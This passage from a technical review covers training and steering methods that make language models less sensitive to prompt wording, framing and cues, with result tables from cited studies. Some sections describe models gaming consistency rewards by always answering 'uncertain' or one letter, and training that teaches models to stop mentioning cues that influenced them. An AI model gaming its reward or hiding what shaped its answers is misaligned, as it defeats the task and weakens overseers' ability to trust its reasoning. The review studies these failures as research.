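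| Model | Accuracy, one format → vote | Spread in points, one format → vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% → 62.5% | 3.2 → 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% → 74.2% | 4.5 → 2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.3% (no vote) | 16.1 (no vote) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.5% (no vote) | 19.0 (no vote) |

The larger models were already much less sensitive to formatting. They may still be sensitive to framing, since FrameBench-HPS found large framing effects in newer models.

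Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested larger changes, including paraphrases and different sentence structures. They trained four Llama and Qwen models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of tasks. Training on varied templates considerably improved the two smallest models' scores with their worst templates. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer. But across the methods they tested, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance.

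They also tested two more complex methods. One penalizes differences between output probabilities, and the other makes internal activations more alike for prompts with the same meaning. With a few exceptions, neither beat plain training on varied templates. On the Llama models, the probability penalty gave the most consistent outputs on the kinds of tasks used in training. On new tasks, that advantage disappeared, and Llama 3.2 1B was less consistent than with any other method that used several templates.

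This is less encouraging than the transfer Hejabi and colleagues found. The two studies used different training methods. Hejabi and colleagues also started from models already trained to follow instructions, while Sadrieh and Štefánik started from models without that training. Neither study used gain and loss frames.

Part of the difficulty may come from how training combines different wordings. Each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to change every parameter to improve the answer. Sadrieh and Štefánik found that for 57% to 64% of parameters, the gradients from different templates had opposite signs, so averaging them cancels part of the update. Using only one template in each training step avoided this and gave the most reliable improvement in worst-case results. Putting all templates for a question in the same step narrowed the gap in results between templates, but mainly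 by making the best results worse.

Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tried to resolve these conflicts. For each parameter, the method finds the direction that most templates favor and averages only the changes in that direction. When all of a model's parameters were trained, this nearly halved the variation in performance on a single example across templates, with little loss of accuracy. This variation matters for framing because a user asks one question in one wording.

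Most of the work of fine-tuning happens before anyone uses the model. In the experiments by Seleznyov and colleagues, each training or testing run took between 1 and 24 hours on one graphics processor. Using the trained model then takes no extra tokens or calls, unlike voting across several prompt formats. But the developer has to be able to train the model, which rules out most users of commercial systems. Developers may also have to repeat the training for each new version.

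### Training a model to be more sensitive

In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) tried to make models more susceptible to one kind of framing so that they could be used to simulate how people respond to misinformation. Their experiment is useful here because it tests whether fine-tuning can change a model's response to one framing without changing its response to others.

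A language model rewrote factual claims in five styles: authoritative, consensus, emotional, prestige and sensationalist. The authoritative version of a claim about a musician's birthplace, for example, begins by attributing it to "a widely recognized authority". Such an attribution is closer to a cue than to an equivalent frame. The models being tested had to say whether the evidence supported or refuted each claim.

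De Lima and colleagues kept the correct labels but reduced the penalty for some mistakes. If a claim was false and written in the target style, its training loss counted for only 30% of the normal amount. They had also tried labeling such claims as true, but the model then accepted far too many claims. To measure the effect, they used the mean probability of "supports" on refuted claims, or MSPR:

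MSPR = (1/N) Σ P("supports" | false claim i)

where N is the number of false claims. A higher MSPR means that the model is more willing to believe false claims. They call a combination of training-set size and loss weight a stability regime if it raises MSPR for the target style by a chosen amount while keeping accuracy within a chosen limit.

The next table shows how MSPR changed for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the same training at full weight. The last column averages the changes for the original claims and the four other styles.

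| Target style | Change for the target style | Average change for other wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative | +0.053 | +0.052 |
| Consensus | +0.018 | +0.016 |
| Emotional | −0.019 | −0.025 |
| Prestige | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| Sensationalist | +0.033 | +0.033 |

As a control, De Lima and colleagues reduced the penalty for a matched number of false claims chosen at random from all styles. This raised MSPR by 0.109 overall, with increases ranging from 0.013 for emotional claims to 0.208 for prestige claims. They conclude that random weakening makes the model more accepting in general, while targeted weakening has more local effects, though they acknowledge some spillover.

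The figures support a less favorable reading. Targeted weakening had a smaller effect than random weakening, but it changed the model's willingness to accept false claims by almost the same amount for every style, including the target. Accuracy stayed at about 54%, which is not very reassuring either, because guessing would give 50%. Mistral 7B also moved in the opposite direction, accepting false claims less readily as the penalty for accepting them fell.

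Training on only one wording may change a model's recommendations without making them less sensitive to framing. Suppose a developer wants a model to recommend a treatment more often under loss wording, and trains it only on loss-framed prompts. The recommendation rate might rise from 50% to 65% under loss wording, but also from 80% to 95% under gain wording, leaving the gap at 30 points. Training on both wordings, with the same target for each, pushes the model to close the gap.

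## Rewarding consistent answers

Fine-tuning a model on paired prompts requires a target answer for each pair, but reinforcement learning can work without one. The model generates its own reasoning and answers, several for each version of a prompt. A program then compares the answers and scores them by the developer's definition of consistency.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against the others in its group:

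advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Researchers have used GRPO to make models less sensitive to option order, paraphrases, cues and the political side of a topic. A developer training a model on gain and loss frames instead would face the same choice of reward.

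### Three ways to score consistency

Suppose a model answers yes or no, and says yes with probability p under gain wording and q under loss wording. Pairwise agreement takes one answer to each wording and compares them:

r = +1 if the two answers match, −1 if they differ

Two independent answers match with probability

P(match) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Majority agreement pools the answers to all wordings and compares each with the most common one:

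r = +1 if the answer is the group's single most common answer, −1 otherwise

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use pairwise agreement for two options and majority agreement for four.

Rate matching ignores whether individual answers match and compares how often a chosen behavior occurs. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, introduced it as rate-matching consistency training (RMCT). The reward for answer i to prompt x is

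r = −(pₓ − p_ref)(Tᵢ − pₓ)

Here Tᵢ is 1 if the answer shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, pₓ is the share of answers to prompt x that show it, and p_ref is the same share for a reference prompt.

The table shows what each design measures for four possible models.

| Yes under gain, loss wording | Pairs that match | Answers equal to the most common one | Gap between the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
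| 80%, 40% | 44% | 60% | 40 points |
| 60%, 60% | 52% | 60% | 0 points |
| 100%, 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 0%, 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. Removing the framing effect, so that both rates are 60%, raises pairwise agreement from 44% to 52%. Making the model certain, so that it always gives the same answer under both wordings, raises it another 48 points to 100%. Majority agreement does not change when the framing effect is removed, because 60% of the pooled answers are "yes" in both cases. Both rewards therefore push the model toward certainty as well as toward ignoring the wording.

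Consistency rewards also turn a slight preference for one answer into always giving that answer. Suppose a model says "yes" 80% of the time under the gain wording and 40% under the other wording. Rewarding pairwise agreement first raises the 40% rate, because "yes" usually matches the answer to the gain wording. Once both rates are above 50%, each pushes the other toward 100%. If the two rates had averaged less than 50%, both would have moved toward 0% instead.

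Rate matching trains a model until it says "yes" equally often under both wordings. Suppose it says "yes" 80% of the time under gain wording and 40% under loss wording. If gain wording is the reference, the reward under loss wording is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for a "yes" and 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16 for a "no", so training makes "yes" more common. Once the loss rate reaches 80%, every reward is zero and training has no further effect. Developers who don't want to treat either wording as correct can use the average of the two rates as the reference, which moves both to 60%.

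Whether certainty is desirable depends on the question. If a treatment decision is close, a model that always says yes doesn't show how close it is. But an uncertain model can give different advice to two people with the same problem, even if they use the same words. Rate matching does not reduce that randomness, so it can remove the framing effect without lowering the repeat baseline.

### Consistent but useless answers

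A model can satisfy all three rewards, as it can a consistency penalty in fine-tuning, by answering "uncertain" to every question. This is a realistic risk for advice, because Zhang and colleagues found that when answers changed between gain and loss wording, nearly all of them changed to or from "uncertain".

A model can also earn the reward by always choosing the same letter if the options stay in the same order. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that a Gemma model trained with RMCT answered D to about half the prompts without cues. Shuffling the options prevents this if the program compares the content of the chosen options rather than their letters, because always answering A would then select different content each time and lose the reward.

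Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, recorded such a collapse during training. They had Qwen2.5 1.5B answer each math problem seven times and rewarded answers that agreed with the others, without checking whether they were correct. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, reached 75.0% after 60 training steps and was 71.8% at step 120, but fell to 0.0% by step 140. The model was by then writing long replies whose final answers mostly fell into one group.

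These were repeated answers to one prompt rather than answers to different wordings, but the incentive is the same. The problem is also easy to miss because the answers improve at first, and a developer who looked only at the agreement reward would think training was going well even as the answers became useless.

### Keeping the answers useful

The simplest protection is to reward correct answers too. Developers can also add a penalty for moving away from the original model:

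total = accuracy reward + λ × consistency reward − β × D

D = Σ P_new(a) ln(P_new(a) / P_original(a))

The weight λ sets the strength of the consistency reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D, is zero if the new model gives each answer a as often as the original did, and grows as those frequencies become more different.

A weak penalty may not stop a model from giving the same answer every time. Suppose a model originally answers "uncertain" 30% of the time and then learns to always say it. For one-word answers, D is ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. With β = 0.05, the value in Imran and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is 0.06. If perfect agreement adds 0.5 to the reward, the model still gains by always answering "uncertain". A much larger β would prevent this, but it would also hinder the changes needed to remove the framing effect.

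A diversity term can also discourage the model from giving every question the same answer. It has to reward variety across questions, because rewarding varied answers to the same question would reduce consistency. One suitable measure is the entropy of the answers to all questions together, which is 0 bits if the model always says "uncertain" and about 1.58 bits if it says yes, no and uncertain equally often. This term can force artificial variety, for example when most of the proposals in the training data are bad ideas and a good adviser should usually say no.

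Joarder and colleagues preserved diversity at the level of words. They added a second reward for confident word choices, which extended stable training, but training still collapsed between steps 240 and 260. They then also penalized changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of diversity. With both additions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept 89% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 340, and a 3-billion-parameter model kept 95%. Each result comes from a single run, so it is unclear how reliably the method prevents collapse.

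### What consistency adds to an accuracy reward

When a question has a correct answer, an accuracy reward alone should make a model more consistent, because a model that is right under every wording never changes its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested how much a consistency reward adds when the order of the options varies. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B on multiple-choice questions, with the options in five different orders, and on comparisons between two chatbot replies, with the replies in both orders.

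Permutation-aware GRPO adds the agreement reward to an accuracy reward. It also calculates each answer's advantage across all the option orders together, so an answer that does well only because of a convenient order is compared with answers given under the other orders. Standard GRPO used the accuracy reward but treated every order as a separate question. The table shows average results over seven benchmarks, with every possible order tested.

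| Model | Consistency: untrained → standard → permutation-aware | Accuracy: untrained → standard → permutation-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.6% → 74.9% → 78.3% | 52.9% → 66.1% → 68.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.9% → 79.0% → 84.8% | 66.7% → 70.0% → 74.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.7% → 87.2% → 88.0% | 73.7% → 79.1% → 79.8% |

Standard GRPO accounts for most of the improvement. The permutation-aware version adds 3 to 6 points of consistency for the smaller models and less than 1 for the largest. It doesn't reduce average accuracy, although part of Qwen3 8B's gain over standard GRPO comes from an odd drop in TinyMMLU accuracy, from 67.4% to 56.6%, under standard training.

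Giving consistency more weight helped little. When Zheng and colleagues doubled the consistency weight λ for Llama, consistency on MT-Bench, a test of comparing replies, rose from 88.0% to 88.6%, while accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

The training also transferred poorly to slightly different changes. In training, the letters and positions of the options changed together. On PreferenceBench, another test of comparing replies, Llama was 87.2% consistent when both changed together, 66.9% when only the order changed, and 62.8% when only the letters did. If training doesn't fully carry over between ways of rearranging the same options, a developer can't expect it to carry over to gain and loss wording.

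A consistency reward helped more with paraphrases in *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025). The paper studied systems that search for documents and then have a language model answer from them. Another model wrote several paraphrases of each question. Because written answers rarely match exactly, the reward measures how similar each answer is to the answers for the other paraphrases:

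rᵢⱼ = (1 / ((n − 1)g)) Σ sim(oᵢⱼ, oᵤₘ), over all paraphrases u ≠ i and all answers m

Here n is the number of paraphrases, g the number of answers to each, and oᵢⱼ the jth answer to paraphrase i. With six paraphrases and four answers each, this takes 480 comparisons per question. The researchers reduced that to 72 by comparing each answer with three randomly chosen others.

The models trained were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. On four sets of short-answer questions, training Llama with both similarity and accuracy rewards raised average consistency, as rated by another language model, from 64% to 79%. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 32% to 46%. Some of the inconsistency came from the search, because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. When every paraphrase came with the same documents, training raised consistency from 77% to 92%, so it made the model itself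 less sensitive to wording.

The researchers tested the two rewards separately by training Qwen2.5 3B on trivia questions.

| Reward | Consistency | Exactly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity only | 79.0% | 51.5% |
| Accuracy only | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Both | 81.8% | 60.0% |

The combination did best on both measures. This may be because, when every answer is wrong, an accuracy reward scores them all the same, whereas a similarity reward still gives the highest score to the one closest to the others. That helps if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

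### Training models to ignore cues

A developer can also change the training data so that following a cue doesn't improve accuracy. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on two-option questions with claims such as "90% of people choose X". The claimed majority was right half the time, so a model that always followed it would do no better than guessing.

Their main reward is 1 for a correct answer, with an adjustment that depends on the cue:

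| Cue points to | Adjustment if the model is right | Adjustment if the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer | Bonus | Penalty |
| The right answer | None | Penalty |

This method rewards correct answers rather than agreement between the answers to two prompts. The model gets no extra credit for agreeing with a correct majority, because that credit would give it a reason to follow the cue again.

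Wang and colleagues trained on 4,637 questions in mathematics, physics, law and chemistry, and tested on 432 in other subjects. The next table gives the results for Qwen3 4B. Stability is the share of answers that stayed the same after the researchers added the cue.

| Test condition | Accuracy before → after | Stability before → after |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 77.0% → 84.4% | not applicable |
| Majority favors the wrong answer | 70.1% → 83.3% | 63.6% → 80.0% |
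| Majority favors the right answer | 83.8% → 91.9% | 90.4% → 89.7% |

Accuracy also rose for Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The training needed a balance of right and wrong cues. When Wang and colleagues used only wrong cues, the model learned to reject the majority's answer instead of ignoring it. Stability under wrong cues rose to 84.2%, but stability under correct cues fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

They also compared this with fine-tuning on written examples of correct reasoning. In a sample of 50 replies, the fine-tuned model talked about thinking independently in 89% but checked its answer by calculation or logical steps in only 12%. The model trained with rewards talked about thinking independently in 72% and checked its answer in 91%. Copying examples can teach a model to talk about independent thinking without checking its answers. Even so, the fine-tuned Qwen3 4B reached 80.5% accuracy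 when given wrong majority cues, close to the 83.3% from training with rewards.

The benefits partly transferred to other cues. Stability rose from 40.6% to 79.7% when the prompt contained a misleading distraction, but only from 68.5% to 72.9% for wrong claims of expert support. It fell slightly, from 38.6% to 36.4%, when reordering the options put the correct answer second. Wang and colleagues did not test framing and list it as an open question.

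RMCT can be used without knowing the correct answers, because it compares how often the model picks the suggested option with and without the cue. Imran and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B on prompts containing an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them with six kinds of cues on much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They compared RMCT with bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which trains the model to copy its own answers to cue-free prompts.

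BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue more than RMCT did. On the five untrained cues, the methods did equally well for Llama, but only RMCT reduced the average effect for GPT-OSS. BCT made GPT-OSS more likely to stick with a wrong answer that the researchers had planted earlier in the conversation. Under RMCT, accuracy without cues went from 13% to 18% for Llama and from 11% to 10% for GPT-OSS, both changes within the margin of error.

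Imran and colleagues developed RMCT mainly to keep models mentioning what influences their answers. BCT trains the model to copy the entire cue-free reply, which also teaches it not to mention the cue. After BCT, both models mentioned the cue much less often, even when it had changed their answer. RMCT scores only the choice, and it largely preserved these mentions, except for GPT-OSS on the trained cue. The mentions help people who read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer.

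The measure of cue-following is somewhat noisy because it compares a single answer given with the cue to a single answer given without it. But switches away from the suggested option were rare compared with switches toward it, so chance alone can't explain the effect.

RMCT needed only 64 training questions, while BCT needed at least 2,000 to have a significant effect. But RMCT sampled 128 answers to each of two prompts for every question, a total of 16,384 answers of up to 20,480 tokens each. It therefore suits cases where good training pairs are scarce but computation is plentiful. As with fine-tuning, the trained model takes no extra computation to run.

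### When no answer is correct

Decisions about risk often have no correct answer to reward, so a developer needs another way to keep a model from giving consistent but empty answers. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) used helpfulness in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, where they wanted a model to treat matched political subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, the same way. The facts differ within each pair, so the experiment did not test frames or paraphrases, but the model could also have become consistent by hedging.

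Half of the roughly 1,000 training prompts asked the model to describe a political topic. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each reply for balance and helpfulness, and the reward multiplied the two:

| Reply | Balance score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
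| Broken | any | 0 | 0 |

Phan and colleagues multiplied the scores, so the evasive reply earned a lower reward than the slanted but informative one. Adding the scores would have tied the two replies at 5. For the other half of the prompts, which asked the model to argue for or against one side, they rewarded direct answers.

After training, Qwen3 14B's score for balanced language rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5, which judged these tests, scored 38.0% for balanced language and 76.3% for helpfulness. On a separate benchmark of opposing political requests, Qwen's even-handedness score rose from 82% to 98%. None of these scores measures factual accuracy.

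Asking for balance in the prompt had a different result. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 its developer's published instructions on even-handedness, its balance score rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The model became more balanced partly by giving less complete answers.

The balance score still depends on a choice of target. The judge compared each reply with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and gave the highest score to replies midway between them. If one example is more extreme than the other, the midpoint is slanted, and the model learns that slant. Choosing the examples is much like choosing which wording of a frame pair to treat as clean.

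The similarity reward for paraphrases also raised consistency without correct answers to train on, using a KL penalty of β = 0.05 to prevent collapse. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, Llama's consistency rose from 62.8% to 72.7%, and the share of answers judged correct rose from 74% to 78%. On Natural Questions, consistency rose from 53.2% to 59.3%, but the share judged correct fell from 61% to 59%.

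That reward would be risky for advice, however, because it measures similarity by shared words. "You should not take the treatment" shares five of its six words with "You should take the treatment", so opposite recommendations can earn a high score. A reward for consistent advice would have to compare what the answers recommend.

Rate matching can do this, but a developer has to choose carefully which behavior to match. In FrameBench-HPS, the most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Matching only the rate of "yes" would miss this change, because that rate is zero under both wordings. Imran and colleagues describe an extension that matches the rate of every possible answer, but they tested only the two-way version.

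A developer would also have to stop the reference rates from drifting. In the cue experiments, the suggested answer was a random wrong option, so there was little to make the model more or less likely to choose it without a cue. With frames, the behavior is the advice, and nothing in the basic reward prevents every rate from drifting toward "uncertain". Imran and colleagues propose an optional anchor reward that pulls the reference rates back to their values before training. They didn't need it for cues, but it would be sensible to add it for frames, using a prompt that states both probabilities as the reference.

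## Matching or steering internal activations

Consistency rewards and most kinds of fine-tuning target a model's answers, but a developer can also target the activations that produce them. The developer can train the model to compute nearly the same activations for two wordings of the same question, or edit the activations while the model runs. If both wordings lead to the same internal state just before the answer, they should lead to the same answer.

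### From the prompt to the answer

A language model splits the prompt into tokens and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, with weights that set how much each earlier token contributes. The MLP then processes each token's vector separately.

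Both parts add their results to the token's activation vector instead of replacing it, so the vector accumulates information from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

A token receives information only from the tokens before it. In the prompt "The treatment has a 40% chance of not working. Should the patient take it?", the vectors for the first four words would be the same under gain wording. The frame can change only the vectors for the framed words and the tokens after them, including the final token, where the answer begins.

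### Training a model to match its own activations

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses the same pairs of clean and altered prompts as BCT but needs no target answers. It minimizes

loss = average of ‖h(altered) − h₀(clean)‖², over all layers and matching tokens

Here h is the running activation vector in the model during training, h₀ is the corresponding vector in the original model, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. h₀ stays fixed as the target, so training cannot lower the loss by moving it toward the activations on the altered prompt.

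Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by running Gemma 2 2B on a prompt with a cue pointing to a wrong answer and replacing its activations with those from the same prompt without the cue. The model then avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Copying activations at a single layer raised the rate to only 65%. They copied activations only for the prompt, and suggest that some of the remaining errors therefore came from the model attending to the cue while it wrote its answer.

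ACT's loss covers only the longest ending that the two prompts share, because matching activations at every token position made training unstable. If the user writes "I think it is B" before a question, the loss covers the question and its options but not the cue.

This rule works less well for frames. Suppose the loss-worded prompt above is paired with "The treatment has a 60% chance of working. Should the patient take it?" The longest shared ending starts at "working", so ACT would train the model to represent that word the same way whether or not "not" comes before it, which could damage the model's handling of negation. Starting at "Should" would be better, because by then both prompts have stated the same facts. If the user asks the question first and gives the odds last, almost no shared tokens follow the frame, so ACT has little to train on.

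### Matching attention or the MLP

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) proposed two narrower targets. Both cover the tokens that the two prompts share. Any shared tokens before the altered text are included but contribute nothing, because their activations are already identical.

Attention matching compares the weights that a token gives to earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel, and each head's weights for a token sum to 1. The loss is

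loss = average of JSD(A_clean, A_altered), over all layers, heads and shared tokens

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

A stands for the attention weights, and KL is the divergence that reinforcement learning uses to keep a model close to its original version. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the weights are identical and has a fixed upper limit. Gautam and colleagues chose JSD over six alternatives because it gave the smoothest training.

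MLP matching compares the activations m inside the MLP, just before it produces its output:

loss = average of [1 − cos(m_altered, m_clean)], over all layers and shared tokens

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Training adjusts only attention and leaves the MLP's weights fixed, so it can affect the MLP's output only by changing which information reaches the MLP.

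The effectiveness of MLP matching depends heavily on the distance measure. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, matching with cosine distance left 13% of the original bias toward suggested answers. Squared differences left 31%, and squared differences between vectors scaled to the same length left 67%.

### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues also tested ACT in the sycophancy experiment that compared BCT with training on old answers. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on the unaltered MMLU questions.

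| Model | Suggestion avoided: untrained, ACT, BCT | MMLU accuracy: untrained, ACT, BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 64.0%, 61.7% | 61.0%, 58.6%, 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 82.4%, 80.0% | 76.9%, 77.7%, 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 73.3%, 74.0% | 65.9%, 66.5%, 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 80.1%, 79.5% | 81.4%, 83.3%, 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 86.7%, 89.2% | 90.3%, 87.8%, 89.1% |

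Their conclusion that ACT and BCT work equally well is fair for the Gemma models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest of the five, which they ran with thinking turned off. On Gemini, ACT's gain was within the margin of error and accuracy fell by 2.5 points, while BCT gained about 3 points and lost about 1 point of accuracy. Gemini already avoided following most suggestions, so neither method had much room to help.

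Consistent answers also don't require consistent activations. Irpan and colleagues found that during BCT, Gemma 3 4B's answers to the clean and altered prompts became more alike while its activations for them moved further apart.

Gautam and colleagues compared all four methods on five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. On one set of questions kept out of training, attention matching left 1.9% of the original bias and MLP matching left 19%, both better than BCT. On MMLU questions with a suggested answer, ACT did best, leaving 3%.

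They report that every trained model stayed within 0.02% of its original score on samples of MMLU and MT-Bench. In a sample of fewer than 5,000 questions, 0.02% is less than one question, so the figure may mean 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 2 percentage points, which would still be a small loss.

None of the four methods worked on a separate sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic. Attention matching almost eliminated Gemma 3 4B's bias on the MMLU questions, yet the model still gave sycophantic answers more than 70% of the time on Anthropic's benchmark. Training had apparently taught it to ignore a suggested option in a multiple-choice question, which is a narrower skill than resisting a user's opinion. Neither study tested gain and loss frames, which are even further from the training data.

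### Steering away from a bias

For activation steering, the developer finds a direction in the space of activations that goes with a bias, then moves the activations the other way. To find such directions, Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one piece of guidance. One version encouraged the model to trust a mental shortcut, such as judging by similar past cases, and the other warned against it. With v as the difference between the average activations for the two versions, scaled to length 1, the edit is

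h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength.

Huang and colleagues first checked whether the activations contain such a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations which version the model has read. In an early design, only one version had a debiasing instruction, and the probe was more than 99% accurate even at the first layer. They recognized that it was detecting the instruction rather than a bias. With guidance in both versions, the average accuracy was 97.8%.

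The revised design is better but has a similar weakness. The two versions still give opposite advice, so a probe can succeed by detecting which advice the model has read, whether or not the model follows it. For judgment biases, accuracy averaged 99.8% over all 80 layers, which leaves little room for low accuracy in the early layers. High accuracy in those layers is what revealed the first design's weakness.

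At the best settings, steering reduced the bias score, the share of responses that show the bias, by 26% to 32% in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Huang and colleagues also measured general ability on 25 benchmarks and report almost no loss for Llama. However, they ran those benchmarks with weaker steering:

| Model and bias family | α for the 26–32% cut | α in the ability tests | Bias cut at that α | Average change in ability |
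|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, judgment | 2.6 | 0.1 | 6% | +0.1 points |
| Llama, information processing | 3.0 | 0.1 | 5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama, social | 1.7 | 0.1 | 9% | −0.9 points |
| Llama, response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 7% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen, judgment | 3.0 | 2.2 | 14% | −19.0 points |
| Qwen, information processing | 3.0 | 1.8 | 13% | −10.8 points |
| Qwen, social | 0.4 | 0.1 | 14% | −0.3 points |
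| Qwen, response | 0.3 | 0.1 | 15% | −1.1 points |

Llama therefore kept its abilities at a strength that barely reduced its bias, and the benchmarks do not show how much ability it would lose with the larger reduction in bias. The loss could be severe. In a preliminary test with ten very easy questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0. A model that can no longer answer such questions may also give fewer responses that count as biased.

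The choice of direction also seems to matter little. Huang and colleagues repeated the steering with 100 random directions. In all eight combinations of model and bias family, the learned direction's effect was statistically indistinguishable from that of the random directions, which did slightly better in three of the combinations. Directions learned for one family also worked almost as well on the others. Huang and colleagues argue that learned directions have a small advantage overall, but the simplest explanation is that any strong disturbance lowers the bias score. These results poorly support their advice to use steering against judgment biases, the family that includes framing.

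### VALIGN's formula

VALIGN, the method from Hwang and colleagues, targets framing more directly. It combines an instruction with two edits to the final token's activation at one layer:

1. A system prompt asks the model to step back from how the options are presented and let its core values guide its judgment.
2. The program adds a value direction ŵ. To find it, the researchers asked the model which values it bases its decisions on and recorded the activation at the end of that question.
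3. The program removes the directions that framing moves. The researchers subtracted the activations for unframed prompts from those for framed ones, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to extract four directions v̂₁ to v̂₄.

Adding the value direction with strength α gives

h* = h + αŵ

The dot product c = h* · v̂ measures how far h* extends along a framing direction of length 1. Subtracting cv̂ removes that part completely, because (h* − cv̂) · v̂ = c − c = 0. The four directions are at right angles to one another, so the program can subtract each part separately:

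h′ = h* − Σ (h* · v̂ᵢ) v̂ᵢ

Suppose the activation has only two numbers and there is one framing direction. The activation is (3, 1) for a neutral prompt and (3, 4) for a framed one. They differ by (0, 3), so the unit vector in the framing direction is v̂ = (0, 1). If ŵ = (0.8, 0.6) and α = 5, steering adds αŵ = (4, 3) to the activation.

| Step | Neutral prompt | Framed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 1) | (3, 4) |
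| Add the value direction | (7, 4) | (7, 7) |
| Remove the framing direction | (7, 0) | (7, 0) |

Adding the value direction moves both prompts by the same amount, so they stay 3 apart. Only the removal brings them together. At the edited layer, adding the value direction can therefore reduce flips only by pushing both prompts toward the same answer.

The edit removes only the part of a frame's effect that lies along the framing direction. If a new kind of frame moved the activation by (1, 2), the edit would remove the 2 and leave the 1. The edit also removes everything else along that direction. If a real emergency moved the activation the same way as urgent wording, the model would lose part of what distinguishes an emergency from a routine case.

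### How much each part of VALIGN contributes

The next table shows the average flip rate on FRAGILE, the same paper's benchmark of rewritten decisions. The middle column gives the result when the model receives a general instruction to rely on its values, without any edit to its activations.

| Model | No remedy | Values instruction only | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 20.8% | 13.2% |
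| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 21.0% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3% | 22.0% | 21.1% |

VALIGN had the lowest flip rate on every model, but its edits made a large difference only for Llama. For Qwen, the instruction alone produced 10.3 of the 11.2 points of improvement.

Hwang and colleagues also removed one part of VALIGN at a time on Llama. These are the flip rates for each kind of framing, with the instruction alone for comparison:

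| Version | Value-tinted | Temporal | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 39.9% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| Values instruction only | 32.7% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| VALIGN without its system prompt | 23.7% | 39.0% | 31.1% |
| VALIGN without the value direction | 28.7% | 12.5% | 13.2% |
| VALIGN without the removal step | 11.9% | 45.6% | 32.5% |
| Full VALIGN | 12.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

They conclude that each part addresses a different source of instability. The results also show that the parts interfere with one another. The value direction cuts flips on value-tinted text by more than half, but without the removal step it raises the other two flip rates well above their levels with no remedy. Much of the removal step's effect is to undo this increase. For vivid wording, the instruction alone works better than the full method.

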